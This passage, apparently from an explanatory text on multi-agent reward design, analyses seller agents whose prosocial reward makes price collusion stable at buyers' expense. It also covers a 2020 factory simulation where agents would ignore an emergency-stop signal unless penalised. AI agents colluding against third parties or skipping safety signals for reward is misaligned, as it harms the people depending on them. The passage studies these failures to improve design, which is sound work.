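Selfish sellers that can't respond to past prices both charge 2. A prosocial weight of 0.45 makes high prices an equilibrium, because a seller that undercuts the other would get an internal reward of 0.55 × 200 = 110, less than the 120 it gets by keeping its price high. By cooperating, the sellers gain 40 in total, while the buyers lose 90. A better prosocial motive or a more reliable contract between the sellers would only make this outcome more stable.

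An older experiment shows the same kind of omission in a factory. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) simulated up to eight agents that carried items between machines. The agents were supposed to freeze during an emergency signal, because anyone in danger would depend on them stopping, but they could finish sooner by ignoring it. Every step reduced an agent's reward by 0.1, so without a penalty for moving during an emergency, the reward favored ignoring the signal.

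Ritz and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for each violation of a requirement, ten times the loss from waiting one step. They concluded that agents could learn to follow such requirements, though some of their constraints slowed learning or reduced performance. The designer still has to think of each requirement in advance, as with the list of worthless soups in Overcooked.

In the fruit market, if the team objective included the buyers' gain, low prices would score 370 and high prices 320, so rewarding both sellers for that total would no longer encourage them to collude. But the designer would have to estimate what a crate is worth to each buyer, which the sales figures alone don't show. Independent sellers would also have little reason to adopt this objective, since each would earn 20 less.
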